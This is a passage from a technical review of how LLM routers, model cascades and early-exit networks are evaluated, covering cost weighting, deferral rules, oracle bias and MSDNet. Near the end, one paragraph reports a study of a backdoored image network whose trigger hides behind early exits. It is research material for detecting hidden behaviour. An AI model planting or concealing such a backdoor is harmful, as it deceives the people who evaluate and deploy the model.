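Prices can also change while the models stay the same. If the large model's price in the ten-query example fell from 20 units to 10, the cascade would still reach 80 per cent with four escalations, at an average cost of 5 units. Its saving over the large model would fall from 55 to 50 per cent. Evaluators who keep the token counts, as Feng and colleagues do, can redraw the curve at the new prices.

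Some researchers avoid prices. *Cost-Aware Contrastive Routing for LLMs* uses a model's parameter count instead of price on two datasets. That number is stable, but it doesn't account for how much text the model generates. Operation counts do, but they don't measure how long a user waits. The choice of unit can considerably change how models compare. Zellinger and Thomson found that, on hard mathematics questions, reasoning models cost 10 to 100 times as much per query as other models but took at most about 10 times as long.

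### How rankings depend on the weight given to cost

Lu and colleagues released the RouterArena benchmark in October 2025 and revised it for a conference in 2026. Its roughly 8,400 queries come from 23 existing datasets and cover the subjects of the Dewey Decimal library system, except religion. RouterArena tests nine open-source routers and three commercial systems: Not Diamond, Microsoft's Azure Model Router and GPT-5. It includes GPT-5 because that model family has a built-in router. The curves for the open-source routers were drawn by removing models above a price limit from their options. The commercial systems mostly appear as single points.

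The leaderboard combines accuracy A with a cost score C in a weighted harmonic mean:

S = (1 + β)AC / (βA + C)

C runs on a logarithmic scale from 1, for a router that costs $0.0044 per 1,000 queries, to 0, for one that costs $200. The weight β, 0.1 by default, sets how much cost matters relative to accuracy. The table shows seven of the twelve systems with their ranks at three values of β.

| System | Accuracy | Cost per 1,000 queries | Rank, β = 0.01 | Rank, β = 0.1 | Rank, β = 1 |
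|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 74.0% | $14.02 | 1 | 5 | 12 |
| Azure Model Router | 68.1% | $0.54 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Not Diamond | 68.0% | $9.34 | 6 | 8 | 11 |
| vLLM Semantic Router | 67.3% | $1.67 | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| CARROT | 67.2% | $2.06 | 4 | 3 | 6 |
| MIRT-BERT | 66.9% | $0.15 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| RouterDC | 32.0% | $0.07 | 12 | 12 | 7 |

GPT-5 falls from first to last place as the weight on cost rises. At equal weights, it ranks five places below RouterDC, which gets two in three queries wrong. Few customers would accept that many errors to save money, so a composite score needs a weight that matches some real use. MIRT-BERT's position is more robust because it came within about 7 points of GPT-5's accuracy for roughly 1 per cent of the cost.

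A single router's accuracy can depend on an unstated setting. RouteLLM scores 47.0 per cent in one of the paper's tables and 62.2 per cent in another, where its cost score implies a far higher price. The tables probably use different thresholds.

Lu and colleagues also compared each router with the best single model available to it. The vLLM Semantic Router and CARROT cost about 35 per cent less than that model and lost under 2 per cent of its accuracy. Most of the others were close to their best model in both cost and accuracy. Not Diamond's router cost 71 per cent more than its best model and reached 87 per cent of that model's accuracy.

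A saving of 35 per cent may not show skilful selection, because choosing between models at random might come close. CARROT can choose between Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which answered 67.7 per cent of the queries correctly, and Llama 3.1 405B, which answered 65.4 per cent. If Llama cost 30 per cent as much as Sonnet, sending half the queries to each at random would save 35 per cent and lose 1.7 per cent of Sonnet's accuracy. The two routers also did not reserve much of their spending for hard queries. The vLLM router spent $1.87 per 1,000 queries on hard queries and $1.56 on easy ones, whereas GPT-5 spent six times as much on hard queries as on easy ones.

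The order of the live public leaderboard has changed since its first release. Xue and colleagues report that R2-Router held first place when a 2026 conference accepted their paper. *LLMRouterBench* (2026), a larger comparison covering 33 models and 21 datasets, found that most routing methods performed about equally well under the same conditions, which gives reason for caution about small leads. Several recent methods, including commercial routers, did not reliably beat a simple baseline.

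In August 2026, Feng and colleagues tested how router rankings change as cost is given more weight. Each router chose among the same 18 open-weight models and was scored as α × performance − β × cost, with five (α, β) pairs from (1.0, 0) to (0.2, 0.8). On general text tasks, RouterDC ranked first when only performance counted and tenth of eleven at the heaviest cost weight. On image and video questions, MLPRouter ranked near the bottom on performance alone but first once β reached 0.4. Always calling the largest model was the most expensive policy, yet its average score on performance alone was only 38.7, compared with 37.9 for the smallest model and 45.5 for the best router.

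Some of these reversals may be noise. Every score on the video set is a multiple of 1/27, which suggests 27 test questions, and every router got between six and nine of them right. But that set makes up one-seventh of the overall quality average, so one more right answer there would have moved SVMRouter from second place to first, above GraphRouter. RouterDC's fall on text tasks is less likely to be noise, because it had a clear lead over most of the other routers when cost did not count.

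### Putting a price on errors

Weights such as 0.2 and 0.8 have no natural meaning, because their effect depends on the scales used for performance and cost. Zellinger and Thomson replace them with prices. The price of an error, λ_E, is the most a user would pay to avoid one wrong answer. Waiting time has a price per second, λ_L, and a refusal to answer has a price λ_A. A query that costs C dollars and takes L seconds then has a total cost of

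C + λ_L L + λ_E (if the answer is wrong) + λ_A (if the system abstains)

The best system has the lowest average total, so the method gives one preferred system and setting for each set of prices. Suppose one unit in the ten-query example is a tenth of a cent and waiting is free. The small model alone costs 0.1 cents per query and gets 50 per cent of queries wrong. Escalating two of the ten queries raises the cost to 0.5 cents per query and lowers the error rate to 30 per cent. Escalating four raises the cost to 0.9 cents and lowers the error rate to 20 per cent. If an error costs 1 cent, the totals are 0.6, 0.8 and 1.1 cents, so the small model alone is best. Two escalations are best at 3 cents per error, and four are best above 4 cents. Each price selects a point on the accuracy–cost curve, and Zellinger and Thomson prove that, under regularity conditions, varying the prices recovers every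 efficient trade-off.

The price of an error is hard to estimate. One illustrative estimate for a wrong medical diagnosis is based on malpractice claims. A payout averages about $500,000, and the figures imply that about one diagnostic error in 1,500 leads to one, so each error costs $333 on average. This covers the doctor's expected legal bill but not the harm to the patient. A hospital and its patients could therefore prefer different systems even if they agreed on every measurement.

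The researchers tested cascades on the hardest questions in MATH, a set of competition problems, using 250 questions to tune the thresholds and another 250 for testing. Each cascade began with one of three smaller or cheaper models, which estimated whether its own answer was right, and ended with a large model, Qwen3 235B. When waiting cost nothing, Qwen3 alone generally beat the cascades once an error cost more than 10 cents. When waiting cost 50 cents per minute, the crossover rose to $10 per error, because Qwen3 is a slow reasoning model and a cascade often avoids using it.

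The cascade that started with Llama 3.1 405B was an exception. It beat Qwen3 alone at error prices up to $10,000, even though Llama 3.1 405B was less accurate on its own than the smaller Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers attribute the cascade's result to the 405B model's better judgement of its own answers. They acknowledge that the 405B model also graded the test, which may have made its self-assessments look better than they were, although it had the reference answers when grading.

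Based on these results, Zellinger and Thomson recommend using the most powerful model for most work that people would otherwise do. They argue that even a reasoning model costs only 1 to 10 cents per query, far less than most mistakes. This is plausible, but the exact crossover prices are sensitive to small changes in the test results. At $10,000 per error, a single extra mistake in 250 test questions adds $40 to the average cost of a query, hundreds of times the price of running the models, so one answer can change the ranking at that price. The paper also gives inconsistent thresholds for when reasoning models become worthwhile, 1 cent per error in one place and 20 cents in another. All the figures reflect the models and prices of mid-2025.

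The method also assumes that an operator will pay for any improvement worth more than it costs. Zellinger and Thomson suspect that fixed budgets are a habit of the IT industry and will matter less as AI systems earn money. An operator with a fixed monthly budget can still use the method by adjusting the price assigned to an error until the average cost fits. This may not work with a per-query cap, which can rule out the large model no matter how high that price is.

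## What determines how much of the gap an escalation rule recovers?

Escalation raises accuracy only when the default path is wrong and the escalated path is right. In the earlier 1,000-query example, the default path got 800 queries right and full escalation got 916. The results might divide like this:

| | Escalated path right | Escalated path wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Default path right | 786 | 14 |
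| Default path wrong | 130 | 70 |

If a rule escalated exactly the 130 queries in the bottom-left cell, the system would answer 930 queries correctly. That is 14 more than with full escalation, which would replace 14 correct answers with wrong ones.

The 70 queries that both paths get wrong are the main difficulty, because escalating them uses computation and corrects nothing. Suppose the budget allows 100 escalations, and a rule detects every default error but cannot distinguish these 70 from the 130 that escalation would correct. On average, it will waste 35 escalations and correct 65 answers, while a perfect rule would correct 100.

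### When low confidence is a poor guide

Most cascades escalate a query when the default model's confidence falls below a threshold. Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, worked out what the best possible rule would do instead. They gave each escalation a price c, measured in accuracy, and looked for the rule that minimises

P(model 1 wrong, query kept) + P(model 2 wrong, query escalated) + c × P(query escalated)

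Let p₁(x) and p₂(x) be the probabilities that the default and escalated models answer query x correctly. The best rule escalates x when

p₂(x) − p₁(x) > c

Raising c lowers the escalation rate, so varying c traces out the best accuracy–cost curve for the two models. A wrong decision loses only the amount by which the difference is above or below c, so mistakes on borderline queries do little harm.

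Suppose the small model has a 30 per cent chance of answering query A correctly and a 60 per cent chance on query B, while the large model has a 35 per cent chance on A and a 95 per cent chance on B. A confidence threshold escalates A first and gains 5 percentage points, whereas the better rule escalates B first and gains 35.

Confidence works as well as the better rule when both rank the queries in the same order. This happens, for example, when the large model is equally likely to be right on every query, because the gain from escalating then depends only on the small model. Jitkrittum and colleagues found something close to this with two image classifiers trained on all of ImageNet, where taking the larger model's confidence into account made little difference.

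The larger model was then trained on every dog picture but only 2 or 4 per cent of the others. The confidence threshold still escalated non-dog pictures whenever the small model was unsure. A rule that compared the two models' confidence escalated mainly dogs and was clearly more accurate at the same escalation rate.

Unreliable labels cause a different failure. In another experiment, the researchers assigned random labels to the training pictures in 10 or 25 of 100 categories. Neither model could learn those categories, so the small model had low confidence on pictures from them, and the threshold escalated those pictures with no gain in accuracy. Ambiguous questions and wrong answer keys would presumably have the same effect on a cascade of language models.

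Comparing the two models' confidence requires running the large model on every query, which a cascade is meant to avoid. The researchers therefore trained a small network to predict the benefit of escalation from the small model's output alone. They trained it on held-out images that both models had classified. The target was 1 if only the large model was right, −1 if only the small model was right, and 0 otherwise.

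This learned rule beat plain confidence in the dog and random-label experiments, and also when some categories were much rarer in training than in testing. But it overfit when the dog specialist had seen 8 per cent of the other pictures. The specialist's advantage was then harder to predict, and the rule did well on its training data but poorly on new pictures. If nothing in the small model's output predicts the large model's errors, a learned rule can do no better than confidence.

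### The best strategy for given estimates

Dekoninck and colleagues extended the analysis to any number of models. For a router, they proved that the earlier rule of picking the model with the highest estimated quality minus λ times its estimated cost is the best strategy under an average budget. When models tie on a query, the router must choose among them at random to use its whole budget. In one of their examples, two models cost 0.9 and 1, and λ is 1. Their estimated qualities on general questions are 0.8 and 0.9, so both score −0.1. The router can then bring its average cost exactly to the budget by adjusting the share of general questions it sends to each model.

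For a cascade, the strategy revises its estimates after each answer, then compares stopping with every possible continuation. A continuation's cost is the total for all the models it would run, and its quality is the expected quality of the best answer among them. Each option's score is its quality minus λ times its cost. Suppose the first answer has an estimated quality of 0.3 and cost 1 unit, and the next model would cost another 2 units and raise the expected quality to 0.6. If λ is 0.1, stopping scores 0.2 and continuing scores 0.3, so the cascade continues. If λ is 1, the scores are −0.7 and −2.4, so it stops. The cascade can therefore stop at a poor answer when no later model is likely to do better, or continue past a weak second model to reach a strong third one.

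A plain confidence threshold matches this strategy only if each model's inference cost is the same for every query, the expected quality of later models does not vary between queries, and a sequence of models is no better than its last member. The condition on later models is much like the constant accuracy under which Jitkrittum and colleagues find confidence sufficient. Language models rarely meet the condition on cost, because some answers are much longer than others.

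These strategies are optimal only for the estimates they receive. To measure how much the estimates matter, Dekoninck and colleagues took RouterBench's stored answers and added random noise to the true quality and cost. The table gives the average height of the accuracy–cost curve, in per cent, with five models available. Cascade routing, their combined method, can call any model at any step.

| | Low noise | Medium noise | High noise |
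|---|---|---|---|
| Random mixing | 69.2 | 69.2 | 69.2 |
| Routing | 81.2 | 74.4 | 71.3 |
| Threshold cascade | 82.3 | 73.0 | 69.5 |
| Optimal cascade | 83.1 | 75.2 | 70.2 |
| Cascade routing | 84.3 | 76.3 | 72.8 |

At any one noise level, the best and worst of the four strategies differ by about 3 points. When noise goes from low to high, each strategy loses 10 to 13 points and most of its advantage over random mixing. An operator would therefore usually gain more from better estimates than from a better strategy.

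Results were similar in experiments with less artificial estimates. On SWE-Bench, where models repair real software, the researchers assumed that the cascade could check each repair with the benchmark's own tests. With ten models, the optimal cascade averaged 53.2 per cent, random mixing 40.5 and the threshold cascade only 38.5, despite its perfect checker. When the score is pass or fail, a threshold cascade must either accept every repair or keep calling models until one passes, even on hopeless tasks.

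Routing did best on a mixture of mathematics and coding questions, where the models were specialists and the router was given each question's source benchmark. It averaged 58.2 per cent, against 47.0 for the threshold cascade. On multiple-choice questions, for which no accurate estimator was available, cascade routing beat random mixing by 1.2 points with Llama models and 3.2 with Gemma. The threshold cascade of Gemma models scored 7.4 points below random mixing.

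### Choosing a score and a number of models

Bouchard also tests some of this theory on language models. In his experiments, two-model cascades beat the best single model within the budget by 2.1 to 8.2 points. His eight models range from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-4o. He computes all nine deferral scores from the call that produced the answer, so they need no further call to a language model. Five summarise the probabilities the model assigned to the tokens it wrote, for example by taking the lowest.

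The other four scores are learned. Two predict whether the current model is right, and the other two, which use the same target as Jitkrittum and colleagues, predict the benefit of escalating. Each pair has one version based on the token probabilities and one based on embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the text of the question and answer. The table compares the gains of the two embedding versions with those of the best token-probability score on each benchmark.

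| | Accuracy of cheapest and best model | Best token-probability score | Embedding, trained on correctness | Embedding, trained on benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 55.4%, 84.3% | 3.9 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 57.9%, 83.0% | 6.5 | 5.3 | 7.2 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 14.5%, 81.8% | 2.8 | 2.1 | 3.5 |
| SimpleQA (obscure facts) | 4.4%, 38.2% | 8.2 | 6.2 | 7.6 |
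| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 17.9%, 70.0% | 7.1 | 4.7 | 7.3 |

Training on the benefit of escalation instead of on correctness added 1.3 to 2.7 points on four of the five benchmarks, as the theory predicts. The improvement was at most 0.6 points when the inputs were token probabilities. Simple token-probability scores were competitive with the learned ones, although picking the best of five after seeing the results slightly overstates their performance.

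Bouchard also compared two-model cascades with cascades of up to three, four and five models. For each budget, he used half the queries to choose the models and thresholds and the other half to test the result, repeating this with 50 random splits. In 118 of 135 comparisons, allowing more models produced no average gain. The largest gain was 0.43 points, on TriviaQA, and the largest loss was 4.5 points, on SimpleQA.

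The losses come from overfitting. A search that allows five models can still choose two, so it never does worse than a two-model search on the queries used for choosing. But a wider search is more likely to pick a combination that did well on those queries by chance. To measure the gain without these losses, Bouchard chose and tested cascades on the same full set of queries. Even then, a third model added at most 0.9 points at any budget, which he attributes to what the deferral scores measure.

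### What a good deferral score has to separate

AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is a common measure of how well a score separates right answers from wrong ones. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. A useless score has an AUROC of 0.5 and a perfect one has 1. In the two-model cascades that Bouchard's search selected, the AUROC of the confidence-based scores averaged between 0.63 and 0.80, depending on the score and benchmark.

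A high AUROC on the default model's answers does not guarantee a useful cascade. Bouchard proved an identity for the gain over random escalation, averaged over all escalation rates from 0 to 100 per cent. With two models of accuracy a₁ and a₂, it is

average gain = a₁(1 − a₁)(AUROC₁ − ½) − a₂(1 − a₂)(AUROC₂ − ½)

AUROC₁ measures how well the default model's score separates the queries that model gets right from those it gets wrong. AUROC₂ measures how well the same score separates the escalated model's right and wrong answers.

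The identity comes from ranking the queries from lowest score to highest, with r as a query's position from 0 to 1. A query escalates at every escalation rate above r, which is a fraction 1 − r of all rates. Under random escalation, its chance of escalating averages ½ across all rates, so using the score changes that average by ½ − r. Escalating the query changes the number of right answers by +1, 0 or −1, so the average gain over random escalation is the mean, across queries, of the product of that change and ½ − r. Splitting the change into the two models' results gives two covariances with r. When each result is either right or wrong, the covariance is a(1 − a)(AUROC − ½), where a is the fraction of results that are right.

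In the 1,000-query example, the accuracies are 80 and 91.6 per cent. Suppose AUROC₁ is 0.80 and AUROC₂ is 0.70. The average gain over random escalation is then 0.16 × 0.30 − 0.077 × 0.20, or about 3.3 points. Averaged over all escalation rates, random escalation recovers half the 11.6-point gap, and this score recovers 78 per cent. If AUROC₂ were also 0.80, the gain would shrink to 2.5 points, even though the score would detect the default model's errors just as well.

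For comparison, a score that ranked all 200 default errors below every right answer, with the errors in random order, would gain 5.3 points. A score that put the 130 useful escalations first and the 14 harmful ones last would gain 6.3. The identity compares rules at equal escalation rates, but rules with equal rates may use different amounts of the inference budget. It also weights all rates equally, including those no operator would choose.

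AUROC₂ is often well above 0.5 because some queries are hard for every model. A question about an obscure fact may lower the small model's confidence, and the large model may get it wrong too. A score that tracks this shared difficulty predicts the small model's errors well, but using it to escalate sends the large model many queries that it also gets wrong.

The problem is worst when the small model is nearly always wrong. On SimpleQA, the cheapest model scores 4.4 per cent and the best 38.2 per cent. In a cascade of those two, knowing that the small model is wrong provides almost no information, and its AUROC has a weight of only 0.042 in the identity, against 0.236 for the large model's. Even if AUROC₁ were 0.90, the score would do worse than random escalation once AUROC₂ exceeded about 0.57.

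Bouchard tested the effect of shared difficulty with simulated scores. Every score had an AUROC of 0.90 for its own model's answers. Some scores reflected only whether that model was right, while others also reflected the query's difficulty, which he measured as the error rate of the other seven models. The table shows the two extremes, using the first model's score in cascades of up to three models.

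| | AUROC₂, own errors only | Gain over random | AUROC₂, most shared difficulty | Gain over random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.68 | 4.5 | 0.89 | 1.4 |
| TriviaQA | 0.71 | 5.7 | 0.91 | 2.0 |
| MATH | 0.67 | 3.9 | 0.93 | −1.1 |
| SimpleQA | 0.59 | 3.2 | 0.79 | −1.8 |
| LiveCodeBench | 0.64 | 5.3 | 0.89 | −0.1 |

When the simulated scores reflected only the model's own errors, adding a third model improved results on four of the five benchmarks, by 0.4 to 1.1 points. When the scores reflected the most difficulty shared across models, that gain disappeared on all four. The simulated scores were built from the answer key, so they show what a better score could achieve but not how to obtain one.

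### The oracle router and the role of luck

Many papers compare routers with an oracle router, which uses the answer key to pick a correct model whenever one exists. In the 1,000-query example, it scores 93.0 per cent. The oracle's lead over the best single model is the share of queries on which that model fails and another succeeds. *Opportunity Is Not Realizability* (2026) points out that this lead shows only that the models' correct answers complement one another. The lead doesn't show that any rule could predict, before the models answer, which one will be right.

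Luck also inflates the oracle's score, because a model may answer a question correctly on one run and wrongly on the next. Suppose two models each have an independent 50 per cent chance of being right on every question. A router that commits to one of them will score 50 per cent on average, however it chooses. An oracle that picks from one recorded answer per model fails only when both are wrong, so it scores 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 75 per cent on average.

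*What Does a Routing Oracle Measure Under Stochastic Decoding?* (Chen, 2026) gives a more extreme case. With ten models that are each right 10 per cent of the time, the oracle scores 65.1 per cent and every router scores 10 per cent. These figures assume that the models succeed independently, and the oracle's score depends on that assumption as well as on each model's accuracy. If the two coin-flip models always succeeded together, the oracle would score 50 per cent, and if exactly one of them succeeded every time, it would score 100 per cent.

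Chen separates the accuracy a perfect router could reach from the extra accuracy an oracle gains by luck. If pₘ is model m's chance of answering a query correctly, a perfect router scores the largest pₘ, and an oracle with one independent answer from each model scores 1 − Π(1 − pₘ). Chen estimated these chances from 30 stored answers per query for each of 11 small open models. Luck added 0.4 points on GSM8K (school mathematics), 3.5 on MATH-500 (competition problems) and 5.1 on GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions).

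Luck adds less when the models are strong and consistent. In *When Strong Reasoners Join the Pool*, Chen (2026) repeated the measurement on MATH-500 with Llama 3.3 70B and two Nvidia Nemotron reasoning models. The smaller Nemotron, Nano, scored 96.1 per cent alone. A perfect router among the three would have scored about 97.4 and the oracle about 98.0, so luck accounted for roughly a third of the oracle's lead. But an oracle based on a single answer per model could have scored from 97.4 to 98.6, depending on which of the 30 runs was kept. Asking Nano three times and counting any right answer also gave 98.0 per cent, so the oracle's score is not evidence that three different models were needed.

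Repeated sampling reduces this problem but introduces a smaller upward bias. If an evaluator estimates each model's accuracy on a query from a few answers and credits the oracle with the highest estimate, the evaluator will tend to pick models that happened to do well. In *The Capability Frontier*, Fowler, Smith and colleagues (2026) show that for equally good models this bias shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of answers. With ten or fewer answers per model, it inflated accuracy by up to 8.7 per cent. After correcting for it, they found that a perfect router among 21 models would average 88.8 per cent on 16 benchmarks, compared with 82.4 per cent for the best single model on each benchmark.

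The correction is uncertain. In the paper's simulations, the basic formula for the error needed about 50 answers per query to fit well, and the study had ten. The paper's subtitle claims that benchmarks miss 82 per cent of model performance, but that figure assumes a free judge that always picks the best of many answers.

The same error affects single models that can use more or less computation. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) tested two small models, Qwen and Llama, that answer a question up to 64 times and return the most common answer. An oracle that chose the best number of attempts for each problem beat a single attempt by 14 points for Qwen and 17 for Llama. These gains were inflated because the same answers were used both to choose the number of attempts and to score the result. After correcting for this, the study estimates a likely gain of 10 to 12 points for Qwen and 11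 to 14 for Llama.

*Dynamic Routing as a New Dimension for Test-time Versatility of LLMs* (2026) proposes a stricter oracle, which counts an option as correct only if it is right in two independent runs. This removes most lucky successes but overcorrects. With the two coin-flip models, it scores 44 per cent, less than either model scores alone. The two oracles can therefore serve as rough upper and lower estimates of what a perfect router would achieve.

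The limit on routers does not apply to cascades, because a cascade decides whether to escalate after the first model has answered. A cascade of the two coin-flip models would reach 75 per cent if it had a perfect checker, such as a complete set of tests for a program. One coin-flip model with two attempts and the same checker would also reach 75 per cent.

### How far real routers fall below the oracle

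*The Routing Plateau* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 21 routing methods on five benchmarks under the same conditions. The best routers were 10.6 to 29.4 points less accurate than the oracle. The top five methods on each benchmark differed by an average of only 0.22 points. A simple method that picks the model that did best on the most similar training questions was consistently among the leaders.

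Luck explains some of this shortfall, but probably not most of it. On one benchmark, Lu and colleagues collected ten answers per model and counted a model as right on a query only if most were right. The oracle's score fell from 82.7 to 81.7 per cent, while the best router scored about 68. This test cannot remove luck entirely, because a model that is right six times in ten counts as always right. But if luck had caused most of the gap, the oracle's score should have fallen much further.

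The researchers think that routers learn which models are strong overall but little about which model suits a particular query. On the same benchmark, 14 per cent of the queries could be answered by only a few of the nine models, and those queries accounted for 65 per cent of the gap to the oracle. The routers kept choosing the strongest models for them, though the right model was often a weaker one. *Unified Deployment-Aware Evaluation of Open Reasoning Language Models* (2026) suggests that such broad knowledge helps little. There, picking the best model and prompting method for each benchmark as a whole raised the average score by only 2 points, from 77.6 to 79.6 per cent.

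Lu and colleagues gave eight routers about 13 times as many labelled queries, used larger networks to represent the text and trained those networks for the task. Accuracy rose by an average of only 1.24 points. Lu and colleagues suggest that a router may need part of a model's answer as input, which would make it more like a cascade.

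## How are early exits inside a single network evaluated?

An early-exit network has output heads (small prediction components) at one or more intermediate layers as well as at the end. A query exits at the first head whose confidence passes a threshold, and the last head answers any remaining queries.

Suppose a network has three exits, which a query reaches after 30, 60 and 100 per cent of the full computation, and 50, 30 and 20 per cent of queries leave at them. As a share of the full computation, the average cost is

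0.5 × 30 + 0.3 × 60 + 0.2 × 100 = 53 per cent

A cascade of three separate models that used the same amounts of computation, with the same share of queries stopping at each stage, would average 30 + 0.5 × 60 + 0.2 × 100 = 80 per cent, because each model processes the query from the start. The figure of 53 per cent excludes the computation used by the exit heads. This is small in an image classifier with a few hundred labels, but in a language model one exit test can take as much arithmetic as several layers, as in Kaplan's 28-layer model.

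The hardest fifth of queries still use 100 per cent of the network's compute. If each query were capped at 60 per cent, these queries would have to stop at the second exit, even though their answers had failed the test there.

### The Multi-Scale Dense Network

Heads that share layers can interfere with each other. The early layers of an image network detect fine detail such as edges, but classifying the whole picture depends on coarser features that normally form later. Training an early head also pushes the layers below it towards features that help that head at the expense of later heads. Huang and colleagues found that adding one intermediate head to a ResNet, a standard image network, could cut the accuracy of its final head by up to 7 per cent. Their Multi-Scale Dense Network (MSDNet) computes coarse features from the first layer onwards. It also connects each layer to all later ones,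 so that later layers can bypass features that serve only an early head.

The researchers tested MSDNet under both of the budgets they had defined. For anytime prediction, they stopped processing every image after the same amount of computation and plotted accuracy against that amount, so they needed no thresholds. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 categories, MSDNet was about 4 to 8 percentage points more accurate than a series of separate networks run one after another, for budgets of 1 to 3 billion operations per image. On the smaller CIFAR-100 dataset, the separate networks did equally well at the lowest budgets, because the first network in the series is small and is optimized only for that budget.

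In budgeted batch classification, the thresholds determined the exit at which each image left the network. With an average of 1.7 billion operations per image, MSDNet classified about 75 per cent of ImageNet images correctly, roughly 6 points more than a ResNet using the same computation. On CIFAR-100, it matched the accuracy of a 110-layer ResNet with a tenth of the computation. The ImageNet curve combines three MSDNets of different depths. At each budget, the researchers plotted the one that had done best on held-out images, so an operator would need all three to match the curve across the full range of budgets.

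### Setting thresholds to meet a budget

Yu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Boosted Dynamic Neural Networks*, kept Huang and colleagues' assumption that a constant share of the images reaching each exit leaves there. Calling that share p, they wrote the average cost as

C = C₁ + (1 − p)C₂ + (1 − p)²C₃ + …

where Cₙ is the computation between exit n − 1 and exit n. In the three-exit example, these pieces are 30, 30 and 40 per cent of the full computation. A budget of 53 per cent then gives p = 0.53, so about 53, 25 and 22 per cent of images leave at the three exits. They then set the thresholds on held-out images, as Huang and colleagues had, using 5,000 for CIFAR-100 and 50,000 for ImageNet.

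The shares of 50, 30 and 20 per cent in the first example also use 53 per cent of the compute. Many combinations meet the same budget, and assuming a constant p selects one of them without considering how accurate each exit is. *EERO* (Valade, Hebiri and Gay, 2024) instead searches for shares that meet the budget while minimising expected error plus a penalty for moving too far from a starting point that favours exits needing less compute. On MSDNet, its accuracy was about the same as with the original rule, so the assumption seems to have done little harm there. The method has the practical advantage of taking the budget directly as an input, and its measured compute use stayed at or below that budget.

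Boosted Dynamic Neural Networks mainly changes how the heads are trained. Normally every head trains on every image, although in use the later heads receive only the harder images that did not exit earlier. Yu and colleagues instead trained each head to correct the combined prediction of the heads before it. On CIFAR-100, this raised accuracy by more than 1 point over MSDNet at the same average budget.

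### Why the last exit is not always the best

The later heads in Yu and colleagues' ImageNet test show that accuracy can fall as computation increases. The table gives the accuracy of the last four of MSDNet's eight heads when each classifies every image.

| | Exit 5 | Exit 6 | Exit 7 | Exit 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operations (billions) | 2.28 | 2.59 | 3.24 | 3.33 |
| Ordinary training | 74.25% | 74.73% | 74.29% | 74.46% |
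| Boosted training | 74.54% | 74.90% | 75.09% | 74.66% |

The differences are under half a point, but in both rows an earlier head does better than the last. In the batch tests, Yu and colleagues stopped raising a threshold once that no longer improved accuracy on held-out images. Some of their accuracy–compute curves are therefore flat at the right-hand end, but might have fallen there if the network had been forced to use the whole budget.

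Much larger changes can cancel out in these averages. In *Shallow-Deep Networks*, Kaya, Hong and Dumitras (2018) added six heads to each of four image networks, at points between 15 and 90 per cent of the full computation. In one version, they froze the original weights and trained only the new heads, which left the final predictions unchanged. The final head of one network, VGG-16, correctly classified 59 per cent of the pictures in Tiny ImageNet, a set with 200 categories. At least one of the network's seven heads was right on 75 per cent, so for 16 per cent of the pictures an early head had the right answer and the last head did not.

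An early head sometimes classifies a picture correctly when the last head gets it wrong. Kaya and colleagues call this overthinking, and they found it in up to half of a network's errors. They suggest that later layers respond to details that distract from the main object. For example, the first head classified a banana correctly from its overall shape, while the last head relied on the exposed tip and output "ice cream". They also use the word for the harmless but wasteful case where the network already has the right answer and keeps computing. If each picture had exited at the first correct head, VGG-16 would have used 43 per cent less computation on average.

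These figures assume an oracle that uses the right answers to choose an exit, and seven attempts at each picture help raise the score to 75 per cent. Using a confidence threshold instead recovered little of the difference. At its best setting, the frozen VGG-16 scored 60.4 per cent, 1.8 points above the original network. When an early head was right and the last head wrong, the early head's confidence averaged only about 0.3, compared with 0.6 for other correct predictions. For most of those pictures, confidence therefore fell below the threshold, and they continued to the last head, which misclassified them.

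Training the heads and the rest of the network together raised the best score to 63.4 per cent, but most of that improvement came from the training rather than the early exits. The sixth head scored 63.1 per cent when it classified every picture. Researchers who compare an early-exit network with its original can therefore attribute to the exits gains that a fixed, slightly shallower network would also achieve.

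The saving also depends on the task. Using half the computation on average, the jointly trained VGG-16 matched the original network's 93.1 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10, which has only ten categories. On Tiny ImageNet it scored 56.2 per cent, 2.4 points below the original.

In another experiment, Kaya and colleagues examined a network with a backdoor, a hidden fault that an attacker plants during training. The network labelled almost any picture with a small white square in the corner as a dog. The fourth head classified 87 per cent of such pictures correctly, and the last head 12 per cent. With a confidence threshold of 0.8, the early-exit version classified 84 per cent correctly. Because early exits mostly hide a fault that full computation reveals, an evaluator looking for hidden behaviour would need to test the network both with and without them.

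### When more computation makes a single answer worse

Average accuracy matters most to an operator who classifies large batches. In anytime prediction, where an outside event decides when the computation stops, how the prediction for each input changes from exit to exit also matters. For example, a fast phone that runs more layers than a slow one should not return a worse answer for the same picture.

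*Towards Anytime Classification in Early-Exit Architectures by Enforcing Conditional Monotonicity* (Jazbec, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) showed that a later exit can do worse than an earlier one on an individual picture. The average accuracy of an MSDNet on CIFAR-100 rose at every exit, but on about 30 per cent of test pictures the network gave the right answer at one exit and a wrong one at a later exit. On about a quarter, the probability it gave the right label fell by at least 50 percentage points at some point. For one picture, that probability was about 75 per cent at the second exit, near zero at the fourth, about 80 per cent at the fifth and sixth, and near zero at the last.

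Their correction combines the current head with all earlier ones. If fᵢ(y) is the raw score that head i gives label y, and the network has M heads, the probability of y at exit m is proportional to

max(f₁(y), 0)^(1/M) × max(f₂(y), 0)^(2/M) × … × max(f_m(y), 0)^(m/M)

Later heads have larger exponents because they are usually more accurate. A negative score at any exit rules out a label from that exit onward.

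Suppose a network with two exits gives a picture scores of 4 for cat, 1 for dog and −2 for fox at the first exit, and 3, 2 and 5 at the second. The ordinary network would change its answer from cat to fox. Under the product rule, the scores after the second exit are 2 × 3 = 6 for cat, 1 × 2 = 2 for dog and 0 for fox, so the probability of cat rises from 67 to 75 per cent. The extra computation has helped if the picture shows a cat, but if it shows a fox, no later exit can correct the answer, because the score for fox stays at 0.

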